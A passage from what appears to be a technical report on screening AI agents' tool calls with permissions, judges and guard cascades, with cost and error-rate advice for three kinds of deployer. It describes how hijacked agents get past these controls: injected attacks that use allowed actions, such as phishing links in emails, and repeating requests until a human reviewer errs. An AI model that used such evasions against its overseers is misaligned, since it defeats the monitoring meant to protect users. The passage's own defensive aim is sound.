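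The attacks that got past the task-specific permissions used actions the task allowed, such as sending an email with a phishing link in its text. Only something that reads the content can catch these attacks, so a screen is still useful behind strict permissions. A person who approves calls is a weak substitute for permissions. In the same simulation, an agent under the attacker's control could repeat its requests until the reviewer made a mistake, and this worked every time unless the number of requests was limited.

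### Three deployers

A company with no labelled runs should start with permissions, since they need no training data. It can then add a strong judge with a written policy and use it only for calls that could do serious damage. For the first few weeks, the judge can record its verdicts without blocking anything, so the company can see how many tasks it would have interrupted and adjust the policy before any user is affected. To measure recall, the company also has to write its own unsafe cases, including vague requests and injections that resemble the user's task. Any corrections people make to the judge's verdicts become the company's first labelled data.

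For a company with high volume and a stable set of tools, a cascade is probably the best choice. At 10 million calls a month, a judge at \$0.003 per call costs \$30,000. If a guard sends only 5% of calls to the judge, this falls to about \$1,500 plus the small cost of running the guard. If labelling, training and testing the guard cost \$20,000, the savings would cover that after about 7 million calls. The main risk is that the guard will clear unsafe calls, and spot checks are unlikely to reveal these misses. If one call in 10,000 is unsafe and the guard misses 5% of those, a random sample of 10,000 cleared calls has about a 5% chance of containing a miss. The company should run a fixed set of known unsafe calls through the whole cascade every week, and again whenever it changes a tool.

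A company that serves agents from many vendors has less use for a guard trained on one agent's runs. It can put permissions in the tools, so that they apply to every agent, and convert all tool calls to one format before screening them. A judge that reads the user's request and the calls, but not the agents' explanations, should be less sensitive to differences between vendors. If customers have different rules, each can have its own policy text. The company should still measure false alarms separately for each vendor's agents. If ten vendors have equal traffic, an overall rate of 1% per call could mean 0.5% for nine of them and 5.5% for the tenth, whose users would have nearly every 50-call task interrupted.
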